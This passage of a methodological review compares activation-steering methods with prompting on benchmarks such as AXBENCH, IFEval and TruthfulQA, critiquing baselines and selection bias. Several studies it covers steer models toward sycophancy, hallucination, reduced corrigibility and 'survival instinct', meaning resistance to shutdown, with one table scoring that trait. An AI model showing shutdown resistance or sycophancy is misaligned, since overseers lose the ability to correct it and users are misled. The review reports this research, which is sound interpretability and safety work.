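*HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce steering vectors. The hypernetwork takes a description of a concept, such as "references to Java interfaces and their implementations", and outputs a vector to add at layer 20. In the best version, it also takes the steered model's activations on the user's request, so the vector can change with the request. The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the steered model with some of the last layers removed, and its training data covers about 16,000 concepts with 72 instructions each. After training, it can produce vectors for concepts outside its training data, whereas ReFT-r1 needs new examples and a new training run for each concept.

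Sun and colleagues test HyperSteer on 500 concepts from its training data, with new instructions, and on 500 concepts that were not in the training data. HyperSteer scores slightly higher than the prompt on the training concepts (0.742 against 0.731 on the smaller model, and 1.091 against 1.075 on the larger), but lower on the new concepts (0.608 against 0.762, and 0.934 against 1.091).

The HyperSteer paper's description of its method as "on par with prompting" is therefore fair for concepts in the training data. For new concepts, HyperSteer trails prompting by about 0.15 on both models. Unseen concepts better match how people use prompts, since someone who wants a new topic can just name it. Even so, HyperSteer does better on unseen concepts than ReFT-r1 does on concepts it has trained on.

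HyperSteer's leads on seen concepts, 0.011 and 0.016, are too small to settle the comparison. Heyman and Vandeputte give the copied prompt scores as 0.731 and 1.075 in their main table but as 0.720 and 1.054 in an appendix. These differences of 0.011 and 0.021 between published scores for the same baseline are at least as large as the leads.

Sun and colleagues took the prompt's scores on seen concepts from AXBENCH. For unseen concepts, they followed the AXBENCH recipe, in which GPT-4o-mini writes the prompt, and they don't report any search among drafts. They also copied the fine-tuning scores from AXBENCH, so LoRA learned each concept from 72 examples, while the hypernetwork learned from more than a million examples across all concepts. The hypernetwork for the smaller Gemma model has almost exactly as many weights as the model itself.

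A closer baseline would be Gemma fine-tuned on the same million examples, with the concept named in the prompt. Sun and colleagues report no such run, so HyperSteer's gains could come from the steering vector or from the much larger training set.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also wrote the example answers used for training, which further complicates the comparison. In early trials, HyperSteer did worse when trained on answers from Gemma. Sun and colleagues suspect that Gemma's answers were poorer or that the judge scores text from its own model higher. If the judge does, every method trained on AXBENCH's example answers has an advantage over prompting, because a prompted Gemma writes in its own style.

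### Prompt Steering Replacement: copying what the prompt does

Heyman and Vandeputte use prompting both as a baseline and as something to learn from. They run the model on the same answer with and without the steering instruction, then subtract the activations to find the change the instruction made at each token. For sycophancy, the change was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others. It tended to be strongest at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards sycophancy or away from it.

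Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), therefore gives each token its own strength:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, w and b are learned weights that set the strength for each token from its own activation, and α is one overall strength. One version of the training matches the steered activations to the prompted ones as closely as possible, while the other trains the steered model to assign a high probability to the example answer. The strongest models steer at every layer. For persona steering, Heyman and Vandeputte drop the training answers in which the prompt failed to produce the trait or the text was incoherent. PSR therefore learns only from the prompt's successes and could in principle do better than the prompt.

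On AXBENCH, the all-layer version trained to match activations scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 on the larger, ahead of the prompt by 0.140 and 0.045. Of the eight combinations of architecture and training tested, only this one beat the prompt on both models. Steering at a single layer never beat the prompt, and its best scores were 0.618 on the smaller model and 0.903 on the larger. The 0.903 came from an ordinary fixed-strength vector trained to imitate the prompted activations, so much of the improvement there comes from the training signal and doesn't require token-by-token strengths.

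On the smaller model, PSR's lead comes from the judge's score for the presence of the concept, which is 1.06 against 0.72 for the prompt. Its relevance score is lower, at 1.43 against 1.76. Prompted answers stay on the question but often leave out the concept. More forceful wording might fix this, with some loss of relevance. Heyman and Vandeputte kept AXBENCH's search over strengths, which allowed them to tune PSR's balance between concept and relevance, but the prompt had a single draft and so only one balance.

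The persona test uses three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating), and the researchers chose their training settings on two others, apathetic and humorous. They took the prompts from an existing persona-steering framework, which has five instructions per trait. For each method, they searched for the steering strength at which the answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, then compared how strongly the answers showed the trait. PSR beat the prompt by about one point out of 100 on two Llama models and by 12 on Qwen2.5-7B.

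Whether single-layer PSR beats the prompt depends on whether their answers are equally coherent. At the prompt's level of coherence, single-layer PSR shows less of the trait than the prompt on all three models. Heyman and Vandeputte point out that it shows more of the trait on two models when the steered answers only have to reach a coherence of 80 out of 100. But the prompt's score is still measured at its original coherence, so the two scores no longer come from equally coherent answers.

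Steering does less well on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys formatting instructions that a script can check, such as avoiding commas or answering in a set format. The best all-layer version here is trained on the probability of the example answers. It trails the prompt by 3.5 points on Phi-3-mini, 0.7 on Mistral 7B and 13.8 on the larger Gemma model, and leads by 1.9 on the smaller Gemma model. The version that won on AXBENCH loses to the prompt on all four models, so no single PSR configuration beats prompting across the three benchmarks.

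Heyman and Vandeputte fixed PSR's overall strength at 1 for IFEval to compare it fairly with an earlier steering method that sets its own strength. Tuning the strength might have helped PSR. They also note that five of the instruction types contain a number or a phrase, such as how many sections to write, which a single vector can't express. Without those types, PSR beats the prompt on three of the four models. That result is useful for understanding the method, but the main comparison is right to include those types, because a prompt can easily ask for three sections. Adding single-layer PSR to the prompt raises accuracy by 7 to 24 points on all four models but makes the text slightly less coherent.

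The fine-tuning scores in the AXBENCH comparison all come from earlier papers. Heyman and Vandeputte report no fine-tuned model for persona steering or IFEval. All-layer PSR is close to a small trained adapter, since it learns two vectors at each layer. Training LoRA to match the same prompted activations would show whether PSR's advantage comes from the method or from its training signal.

### Contrastive Covariance Steering: removing what the examples share

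Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, address a weakness of the difference in means. If most of the examples that mention rental equipment are also about building work, the steering vector will carry some building work too. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), starts from the target concept's mean activation minus the average of the means for all concepts. It then builds the matrix

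A = S(target) − r · average S(other concepts)

where S describes how a concept's activations spread around the common centre, and r sets how heavily to penalise directions that other concepts share. CCS finds the k directions in which A is largest and discards the part of the vector that lies outside them. This needs no training, and the result is one vector added at one layer.

In a test on ten AXBENCH concepts, Xenos and colleagues rebuilt the vectors from examples of which about 90% came from one unrelated topic. The score fell by 46% without the filtering step and by 12% with it, which is good evidence that the filter works as intended.

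On AXBENCH, CCS beats every other steering method tested but not the prompt. CCS scores 0.78 against the prompt's 0.97 on Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.86 against 1.05 on Qwen3-8B, and 0.84 against 1.03 on the larger Gemma 2 model, a gap of about 0.19 on each. These scores cover 50 of the 500 concepts and come from a different judge, Qwen2.5-32B, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the other papers.

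CCS leads the prompt on all three models on the other three benchmarks, which are TruthfulQA, a set of Big Five personality traits (BIG5) and a set of emotions to express in short writing tasks (Emotion). On BIG5, it leads by 12.0 points out of 100 on Gemma but only 0.5 on Qwen.

Xenos and colleagues also tried one shared pair of k and r for every concept. Choosing the pair separately for each AXBENCH concept raised the score by 0.14 to 0.19 more than sharing one pair, which closed a little under half of the gap to the prompt on Llama and Gemma and about half on Qwen. In both cases, the strength could vary by concept.

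The prompt received no comparable tuning. Xenos and colleagues describe it as a short instruction and give the example "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses", with the concept's name filled in. They don't report trying other wordings. The values they chose for AXBENCH include six settings of k and 14 of r. If they tried every pair at all 11 strengths, they had 924 CCS settings to choose from for each concept, compared with 11 for the difference in means and one for the prompt.

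They also choose k and r by cross-validation on the evaluation prompts, but pick the strength with the highest score without cross-validating it, which leaves some selection bias in favor of CCS. The bias could be noticeable on AXBENCH, which has few instructions per concept. CCS's loss to the prompt there is more convincing because it came despite this advantage. The bias matters less on BIG5, where each trait has about 90 or 100 prompts, though it could still account for a lead as small as half a point.

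The TruthfulQA result depends heavily on the prompt. On Gemma, the unsteered model scores 79.5, and adding the instruction lowers that to 71.9. CCS scores 92.2, which is 20.3 points above the prompted model but only 12.7 above the unsteered one. Li and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt beat steering on this benchmark, although on a much older model. Xenos and colleagues didn't try worked examples, and they included no fine-tuning baseline on any benchmark.

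They also had 23 people rate 296 answers, and the steering methods ranked in the same order as they did under the LLM judge. But the human study left out the prompt, so it can't confirm how steering compares with prompting.

In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, Xenos and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations on five concepts. Near the start, 93% of the CCS answers and 91% of the prompted ones scored at least 1 out of 2 for both concept and fluency. By the end, this had fallen to 80% for CCS and 71% for the prompt. The prompted model stayed fluent but stopped mentioning the concept in some answers. With CCS the concept stayed, but the share of fluent answers fell from 98% to 83%. After the first turn, the judge didn't score whether answers addressed the user's message, which strongly steered models often do badly. The researchers don't report repeating the instruction at later turns, an obvious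 way to improve the prompt.

### The scores side by side

AXBENCH scores run from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 100. Where a row covers several models, the scores are in the same order as the models. The PSR rows use the all-layer version that did best overall on each benchmark.

| Method | Model | Benchmark | Prompt | Steering | Tuning of the prompt | Tuning of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
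| RePS vector | Gemma 2 2B, 9B | AXBENCH | 0.731, 1.075 | 0.606, 0.892 | None; scores copied | Not stated with the copied scores |
| HyperSteer, seen concepts | Gemma 2 2B, 9B | AXBENCH | 0.731, 1.075 | 0.742, 1.091 | None; scores copied | Trained on about 16,000 concepts; number of strengths tried not stated |
| HyperSteer, unseen concepts | Gemma 2 2B, 9B | AXBENCH | 0.762, 1.091 | 0.608, 0.934 | AXBENCH recipe; no search stated | Same as above |
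| PSR | Gemma 2 2B, 9B | AXBENCH | 0.731, 1.075 | 0.871, 1.120 | None; scores copied | AXBENCH's search over strengths for each concept |
| PSR | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Persona traits | 91.5, 95.7, 71.6 | 92.5, 96.4, 83.9 | Five existing instructions per trait; no search stated | Strength searched to match the prompt's coherence |
| PSR | Phi-3-mini, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B | IFEval | 72.5, 66.8, 61.8, 85.7 | 69.0, 68.7, 61.1, 71.9 | Benchmark's own instructions; no search stated | Strength fixed at 1 |
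| CCS | Gemma 2 9B | AXBENCH (50 concepts) | 1.03 | 0.84 | Short instruction; no search stated | k, r and strength chosen for each concept |
| CCS | Gemma 2 9B | TruthfulQA | 71.9 | 92.2 | Short instruction; no search stated | k, r and strength chosen on each half of the data |
| CCS | Gemma 2 9B | BIG5 | 70.4 | 82.4 | Short instruction; no search stated | k, r and strength chosen for each trait |
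| CCS | Gemma 2 9B | Emotion | 76.7 | 89.4 | Short instruction; no search stated | k, r and strength chosen for each emotion |

No row contains a prompt that the researchers report having tuned.

### How far the gap has moved

Steering has clearly improved on AXBENCH. At layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, ReFT-r1 trailed the prompt by 0.445, while the best single-layer vector now trails it by 0.172. On the smaller model, the gap has shrunk from 0.222 to 0.113. The prompt baseline didn't change, so a weaker baseline can't explain these gains.

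It is much less certain that steering has overtaken prompting, because that depends on how good the prompt could have been. All-layer PSR is the only method in the table whose lead on AXBENCH is larger than the difference between two published scores for the same prompt. In the earlier worked example, searching 14 drafts raised the score by roughly 0.05 to 0.11. A gain of 0.05 would eliminate PSR's lead on the larger model, but its lead of 0.140 on the smaller model is larger than even a gain of 0.11.

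Outside AXBENCH, the size of steering's lead depends even more on the baseline, because the prompts were short or taken from existing sets. On TruthfulQA, CCS leads the prompted model by 20 points, but its lead over the unprompted model is more than a third smaller. Its leads of about 12 points on BIG5 and Emotion are large enough that a better prompt might not erase them, but nobody has tested one.

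There is less evidence on fine-tuning. Only the RePS team retrained LoRA and LoReFT, and on the smaller model both then beat the RePS steering vector and the prompt. The HyperSteer and PSR teams copied their fine-tuning scores, and the CCS team had none, so it isn't yet clear whether the newer methods beat fine-tuning done with the same data and care.

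## What disappears when papers report selected behaviours, layers, models or averages?

Most published scores for steering methods are averages over many inputs, on a few models and usually at one chosen layer. Even an accurate average can leave out how many answers got worse, or whether the method works on another model. Several teams have since run the missing tests. Most re-tested Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), the difference-in-means method of Panickssery and colleagues, because it is simple and popular.

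### Behaviours and inputs

Panickssery and colleagues tested CAA on seven behaviours and reported the average result for each. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested it on 40 datasets in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using Llama 2 7B Chat and the larger Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They kept the earlier datasets on AI risk, sycophancy and truthfulness and drew the others at random from a public collection of more than 100 traits and opinions, such as interest in science or belief in a moral theory. Random selection stops researchers from picking behaviours they expect steering to work well on.

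Each question offers two answers, one of which matches the behaviour. The team measured the model's preference with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to candidate tokens before it turns them into probabilities:

m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

When m is 0, the two answers are equally likely. When m is 1, the model gives the matching answer 73% of the probability that the two share. Tan and colleagues computed m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line through the points. They call the slope of that line steerability. Because the strengths are evenly spaced around zero, the slope works out as

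steerability = (1/7) · Σ α·m(α)

If m rises steadily from −2 at the lowest strength to 1 at the highest, the steerability is 1, and the probability of the matching answer increases from 12% to 73%. If the slope is negative, steering towards the behaviour makes the matching answer less likely, and the input is anti-steerable.

A positive average can include many anti-steerable inputs, which steering pushes in the wrong direction. If 60 questions out of 100 have a steerability of 1 and the other 40 have −0.5, the average is 0.4, and a paper that gives only the average will report that steering works. Tan and colleagues found that steerability varied widely within every behaviour and was always negative for some inputs. On several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would probably push about half the inputs each way, so on those datasets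 CAA was hardly better than chance at moving the model in the right direction.

The share of anti-steerable inputs counts every reversal equally, so a question on which m drops from 3.0 to 2.9 counts as much as one on which the model switches to the other answer. The share therefore measures how often steering pushed the wrong way, but not how many answers changed.

Part of the spread comes from the format of the questions. The matching answer can be option A or option B, and in many datasets it can also be "Yes" or "No". Tan and colleagues balanced these when they built the vectors, but on a corrigibility dataset (about accepting changes to one's goals) the model was still easier to steer when the matching answer was B. The reverse held on a self-awareness dataset. This effect, which they call steerability bias, explains a large part of the variance on some datasets and little on others,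 and they give no overall percentage. A vector that partly encoded "choose B" would help on half of the questions and hurt on the rest, which would split the inputs into two clusters. Some datasets show two clusters, including myopic reward, for which Panickssery and colleagues had reported a clear rise in the average.

The team checked whether the hard behaviours needed a different layer by repeating its layer search on the datasets where steering worked worst. The best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. The team also found similar trends with other ranges of steering strength.

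The datasets that steered well on Llama mostly steered well on Qwen too (rank correlation 0.77). The choice of behaviours therefore matters more, because some are reliably easier to steer than others. A researcher who reuses behaviours from earlier successful papers will probably succeed again and learn little about other behaviours. That would fit the near-total success that Wehner and colleagues counted for the most popular concepts.

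Tan and colleagues also applied vectors under prompts other than those used to build them, such as prompts with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. Vectors that worked in the original setting mostly kept working, but their effect was weaker on average. Transfer tended to be worse when the new prompt changed the unsteered model's behaviour more, although the correlation was weak (−0.26 on Llama and −0.46 on Qwen). If the pattern holds up, it is a problem for steering, because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

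Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would make the vectors more reliable. They varied whether the prompts included an answer already filled in after the question, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. They tested all seven combinations that included at least one of these. For each combination and each of 36 datasets, they built a vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 questions. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 13, as Tan and colleagues had, and compared the model steered at a strength of 1 with the unsteered model.

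All seven prompt types raised the average preference for the matching answer, and none was clearly best. But the preference fell for about a third of all inputs. That share ranged from 29% to 43% across prompt types and from 3% to 50% across datasets. On the six least steerable datasets, the preference fell for about half of the inputs, and for some prompt types the average effect was negative too. The same model, layer and recipe would therefore look strong and fairly reliable in a paper that used only the best datasets, and useless in one that used only the worst.

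The seven prompt types also produced quite different vectors for the same behaviour. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Since the vectors still performed alike, Braun and colleagues looked for the cause in the datasets. They project the activations of the positive and negative examples onto the steering direction and calculate how well the two groups separate:

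d′ = |mean of positives − mean of negatives| / √(½ · (variance of positives + variance of negatives))

Datasets with a high d′ had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. In a thesis on the same datasets and model, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) argues that steering is unreliable when a single direction represents the behaviour poorly.

Neither team measured how often a written instruction backfires, so their results can't show that steering is less reliable than prompting. Prompts also fail on many inputs, as they did in AXBENCH, but leaving out a topic is a milder failure than moving towards the opposite behaviour.

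### Models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) re-tested three existing steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. The original studies had each used only a few models.

The first method, DoLa, aims to make answers more factual. At each token, it computes provisional predictions from earlier layers and picks the layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's. It then favours tokens whose probability rose most between those two layers. Wehner and colleagues' definition makes DoLa a decoding method because it doesn't change the activations, but Da Silva and colleagues class it as steering. Its inventors reported results only on the first generation of Llama models.

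Da Silva and colleagues ran it on ten models. The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with one true answer, and on FACTOR, which tests whether a model prefers a factual continuation of a news text.

| Model | TruthfulQA, unsteered | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, unsteered | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 26 | 32 | 58 | 63 |
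| Llama 2 7B | 29 | 29 | 72 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | 51 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 | 69 | 68 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 | 25 | 67 | 67 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 | 34 | 83 | 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 35 | 85 | 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | 82 | 82 |

With DoLa, two of the ten models gained on TruthfulQA, five stayed level and three lost. On FACTOR, three gained, four stayed level and three lost. Only Llama 7B, which is from the model family in the original study, gained on both. Averaged over the ten models, DoLa changed the TruthfulQA score by −0.1 points and the FACTOR score by +0.2.

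These figures favour DoLa because, for each model, Da Silva and colleagues tried four ranges of layers and six values of a threshold that discards unlikely tokens, then reported the highest-scoring setting. With the threshold at 0.1, the value used in the original DoLa study, no model clearly beat its unsteered score on TruthfulQA, even with the best range of layers.

They also found an error in DoLa's original scoring. It added up token scores that were always positive, which favoured longer answers, and the true answer is sometimes the longest option. On a second TruthfulQA measure, the share of probability on true answers, DoLa raised Llama 7B from 41% to 64% with the original scoring but only to 52% with the corrected scoring. About half of the reported gain on that measure therefore came from the scoring error.

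The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are closer to ordinary steering. Both are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. A researcher gives the model pairs such as words and their antonyms, extracts a vector from its activations, and inserts the vector when the model sees a new word without examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads. A task vector is the whole activation at one layer, and it overwrites the model's own activation there.

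Da Silva and colleagues tested 11 tasks, covering antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They compared each vector with a prompt containing five worked examples. The table shows the percentage of model-task combinations in which the vector's accuracy exceeded a given fraction of the prompt's accuracy.

| Method | Over 50% of the prompt's accuracy | Over 75% | Over 90% | Over 100% |
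|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, after a search | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

The search for function vectors covered eight numbers of attention heads, eight strengths and every layer, or 2,048 settings on a 32-layer model. The reported accuracy is the best that any setting reached on the 50 test pairs, so selection bias inflates the figures in the second row. Even so, the vector reached at most half of the prompt's accuracy in about a quarter of the combinations.

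These percentages count combinations, not models, and compare the vectors with a five-example prompt, so they don't show how many models lost accuracy compared with no steering. A vector that reaches 40% of the prompt's accuracy could still be a large improvement on the model without examples. The table is stronger evidence about whether the vectors can replace worked examples, which is the use their inventors proposed.

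Testing only a few models would have given misleading results. In the task vector test, all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more did reasonably well. On average, function vectors worked better in instruction-trained models than in their base versions, while task vectors worked worse. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures and found no pattern that would predict where a method fails, apart from unusual behaviour in one Gemma model.

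### Layers

Even within one model, the choice of layer can decide whether steering appears to work. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B towards five behaviours, at each of 22 layers and with five strengths per layer, to test whether d′ could predict a good layer without a full search. For this test, they report scores per behaviour for the unsteered model, the layer with the highest d′, the best of the top three layers by d′, and the best of all 22 layers. They chose the best layers on a selection set and measured all four scores on a separate test set.

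On multiple-choice questions about hallucination, unsteered Llama picked the hallucinated answer 36% of the time. Steering at the layer with the highest d′ raised that to 48%, and steering at the best layer raised it to 80%. Either layer is a defensible choice, but reporting only the first result would give readers a very different view of the method than reporting only the second. Steering at the highest-d′ layer lowered Llama's sycophancy slightly instead of raising it, from 86% to 82%, a difference of only two questions out of 50.

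Hundia and colleagues report that the highest-d′ layer recovers a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement. The 15 individual figures, calculated from their printed scores, run from 100% down to 27%, plus −200% for sycophancy on Llama, where the best layer improved the score by only one question. The median is a sensible choice given such an outlier, but it doesn't show that the highest-d′ layer might recover very little for a particular behaviour.

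The spread was larger in open-ended answers. Hundia and colleagues built vectors in three ways: from the average activation over a whole response, from the last token of a response, and from the last token of a prompt whose system message tells the model to show or avoid the behaviour. They had GPT-4o-mini judge the steered answers and rescaled its scores to between 0 and 1. The table gives their results for survival instinct, meaning resistance to being shut down.

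| Vector built from | Model | Unsteered | Layer with highest d′ | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | Gemma 2 9B | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Whole response | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Whole response | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Last response token | Gemma 2 9B | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Last response token | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Last response token | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
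| Prompt only | Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Prompt only | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Prompt only | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

Whole-response vectors barely steer survival instinct in Qwen at any layer. The best layer reaches 0.45, against 0.39 without steering. That gap is no bigger than the noise, since the unsteered Qwen scores vary from 0.33 to 0.41 across the three set-ups and each score rests on only 32 answers. The prompt-only vector reaches 0.99, so someone who tested only whole-response vectors would wrongly conclude that survival instinct can't be steered in Qwen.

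This weakens Tan and colleagues' conclusion that some behaviours are unsteerable. They searched over layers, which ruled out a poor choice of layer as the explanation, but they built all their vectors in one way. Braun and colleagues tried seven ways and found little difference, though only on multiple-choice questions. The way of building the vector seems to matter far more in open-ended text. Hundia and colleagues build their vector from the effect of a system prompt, but they don't report prompt-only results, which would show how well that prompt works by itself.

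Some layers give no usable result. Strong steering often produces broken text, and an LLM judge may still give it a high score for the behaviour. In one example, Gemma steered strongly towards corrigibility wrote the same question over and over. The judge gave this output +3 for corrigibility on a scale from −5 to 5, and 0 for fluency. Hundia and colleagues therefore accepted a strength at a given layer only if more than 28 of 32 answers were at least somewhat fluent. For last-token vectors steering Llama towards myopic reward, no strength passed this filter at eight of the 22 layers. Without the filter, those layers would still have received scores.

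### Test format

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but people mostly use language models to write text. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argue that success on multiple-choice questions doesn't guarantee success in generated text. In their example, they steered Llama 2 7B Chat with a CAA vector for corrigibility, under a system prompt telling the model never to let users change it. When asked in multiple-choice form whether it would accept a more formal tone, the steered model agreed, but when asked without the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

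That is one question with one randomly sampled answer in each format, so it shows only that the two formats can disagree. The larger main experiment used 50 open-ended prompts per dataset. GPT-4 wrote two continuations for each prompt, one showing the behaviour and one opposing it, and the team measured the likelihood the model assigned to each continuation with and without steering. They applied CAA with Panickssery and colleagues' vectors at layer 13 and a strength of 2, and tested Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), Li and colleagues' method for truthfulness.

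Their metric focuses on the matching continuations that were least likely under the unsteered model and the opposing ones that were most likely. In the table, "rise" is the increase in the rescaled log-likelihood of the matching continuations, and "fall" is the decrease for the opposing ones. Successful steering makes both positive.

| Vector (method) | Rise, weakest 25% | Rise, weakest 50% | Rise, weakest 75% | Fall, weakest 25% | Fall, weakest 50% | Fall, weakest 75% |
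|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (ITI) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Away from hallucination (CAA) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Corrigibility (CAA) | −0.01 | −0.001 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| Myopia (CAA) | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Towards hallucination (CAA) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sycophancy (CAA) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

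ITI does best, and the vector against hallucination mainly makes false statements less likely. The corrigibility and myopia vectors don't make their target behaviours more likely. The sycophancy row measures a side effect on truthfulness, which is almost zero.

Pres and colleagues conclude that CAA performs worse than earlier reports suggested, but the table supports a milder version of that claim. Adding the rise and the fall for the same share of cases gives the change in the model's preference between the continuations. In the five rows that test the vector's own behaviour, 14 of the 15 sums are positive, so steering nearly always moved the preference in the intended direction, though often by very little. The paper gives no error bars for these numbers. It also doesn't score the multiple-choice results on the same scale, so the table can't show how much of the effect disappears in open-ended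 text.

The test is also limited because it measures the probability the model assigns to text GPT-4 wrote, not what the model writes itself, as Pres and colleagues acknowledge. They used one layer and one strength for CAA and tuned neither for open-ended text; Panickssery and colleagues had chosen the layer using multiple-choice questions. The critics therefore left the steering method untuned, whereas the usual complaint is about untuned baselines.

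Tuning might have made a large difference. Myopia and corrigibility, which had the weakest results in that table, are among the five behaviours that Hundia and colleagues steered in open-ended answers. Using vectors built from whole responses and a search over layers and strengths, they raised Gemma's score for myopic reward from 0.33 to 1.00 and its corrigibility score from 0.59 to 0.97. The two studies used different models, vectors and scoring methods, so these results don't refute Pres and colleagues. They do suggest that vectors built from multiple-choice answers transfer badly to open-ended text, and that steering can still work there when researchers build and tune it for that purpose.

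Reading only the generated text can also make steering look less effective than it is. Pres and colleagues steered a model towards myopia, told it in the system prompt to be farsighted, and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. The steered model chose to wait, but another random sample could easily have gone the other way. At the word that decided the answer, the model gave "latter" (the patient option) and "immediate" a 39% probability each, while none of the unsteered model's ten most likely words was myopic.

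### Variation and concealment

The five teams show that results vary a great deal with the input, the behaviour, the model, the layer and the way the vector is built, so a paper that covers a small part of that range can mislead readers. None of the five studies offers evidence that researchers saw bad results and left them out. Tan and colleagues say only that earlier papers didn't study the variance, which "potentially leads to over-optimistic claims" because error bars are missing.

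Several of the gaps have innocent explanations. Five of the ten models in the DoLa test came out in 2024, after the first version of the DoLa paper, so that version couldn't have included them. The scoring problem looks like a mistake. Panickssery and colleagues reported results unfavourable to their method, including a small fall in sycophancy on the 13B model, and they tested open-ended answers as well as multiple-choice ones.

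Published results can also be skewed even when no individual researcher hides anything. Suppose ten teams had each tried DoLa on one of the ten models in the table, and only the teams that saw a gain on TruthfulQA had written a paper. There would be two papers, with an average gain of 4.5 points, although the average effect across all ten models is about zero. Wehner and colleagues suspect that something like this happens, and their count for the most popular concepts is the closest thing to evidence for it. But that count could also arise because researchers keep choosing concepts that are known to steer well. Distinguishing between these explanations would require records of unpublished experiments.

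The evidence of variation also has weaknesses. The figures for anti-steerable inputs come from multiple-choice questions, and mostly from layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model. Tan and colleagues add one other model for their main analysis, and Hundia and colleagues test newer models but don't count reversals. The critical papers also share authors. David Krueger co-authored both the Braun and the Pres papers, and he and Daniel Tan co-authored the Wehner survey, which found that steering usually outperforms other methods. These critics are therefore unlikely to have been simply hostile to steering, but their studies are not fully independent of each other. Teams testing reliability also have a reason to prefer striking results, because a paper reporting that CAA works about as well as everyone thought would be harder to publish.

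## What does a fair comparison require?

Supporters of steering have compared it with untuned prompts, and at least one team of critics left the steering method untuned, so the same rules should apply to both groups. A fair comparison takes eight steps. Four papers from 2026 show how to do some of them well, but each falls short on others.

### Step 1: State the claim

A study's claim determines which baselines it needs and what the researcher has to hold equal. A researcher who claims in advance that steering beats prompting can't switch to the weaker claim that steering works if prompting does better.

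*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) tests the narrow claim that it matters which tokens a method steers. It replaces steering at every token with a gate, a rule that determines at each token whether to add the steering vector. One gate, CFP, steers the tokens whose activations point least towards the desired behaviour. Another, CLABS, also keeps a running average over roughly the last five tokens and steers more often when recent text has drifted away from that behaviour.

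To isolate the choice of tokens, they gave every gate the same steering vector, layer and strength, and set each gate to steer the same share of tokens. The share is hard to match because steering one token changes the activations that the gate reads at later tokens, so they adjusted each gate on 100 separate texts with steering on. On the test prompts, the share stayed within 0.04 of the target for every gate. At the smallest shares, CFP and CLABS shifted the behaviour two to three times as much as a gate that picks tokens at random, which is good evidence for the narrow claim.

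The design gives weaker support for broader claims. Eshraghi and colleagues chose one strength per model and behaviour, the largest that kept the text fluent on the calibration texts, but a strength that suits one gate may not suit another. They report that CFP and CLABS beat a prompt once the gates can steer more than the smallest share of tokens. However, they refined the prompt by hand and searched for the threshold automatically, so the tuning effort is hard to compare. They also include no fine-tuned model.

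### Step 2: Give every method the same information

If one method learns from more or better examples, it may win because of the data. Every method should have access to the same task description and the same pool of examples, even if some methods can't use all of them.

In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), every steering method learns from the same pairs of good and bad answers, up to 1,000 pairs per task. The paper's own method, AUSteer, rescales at most 100 individual numbers inside the activations, while other methods change hundreds or thousands at once. The paper compares AUSteer with three or four other steering methods, depending on the model, on question answering, arithmetic and open-ended writing.

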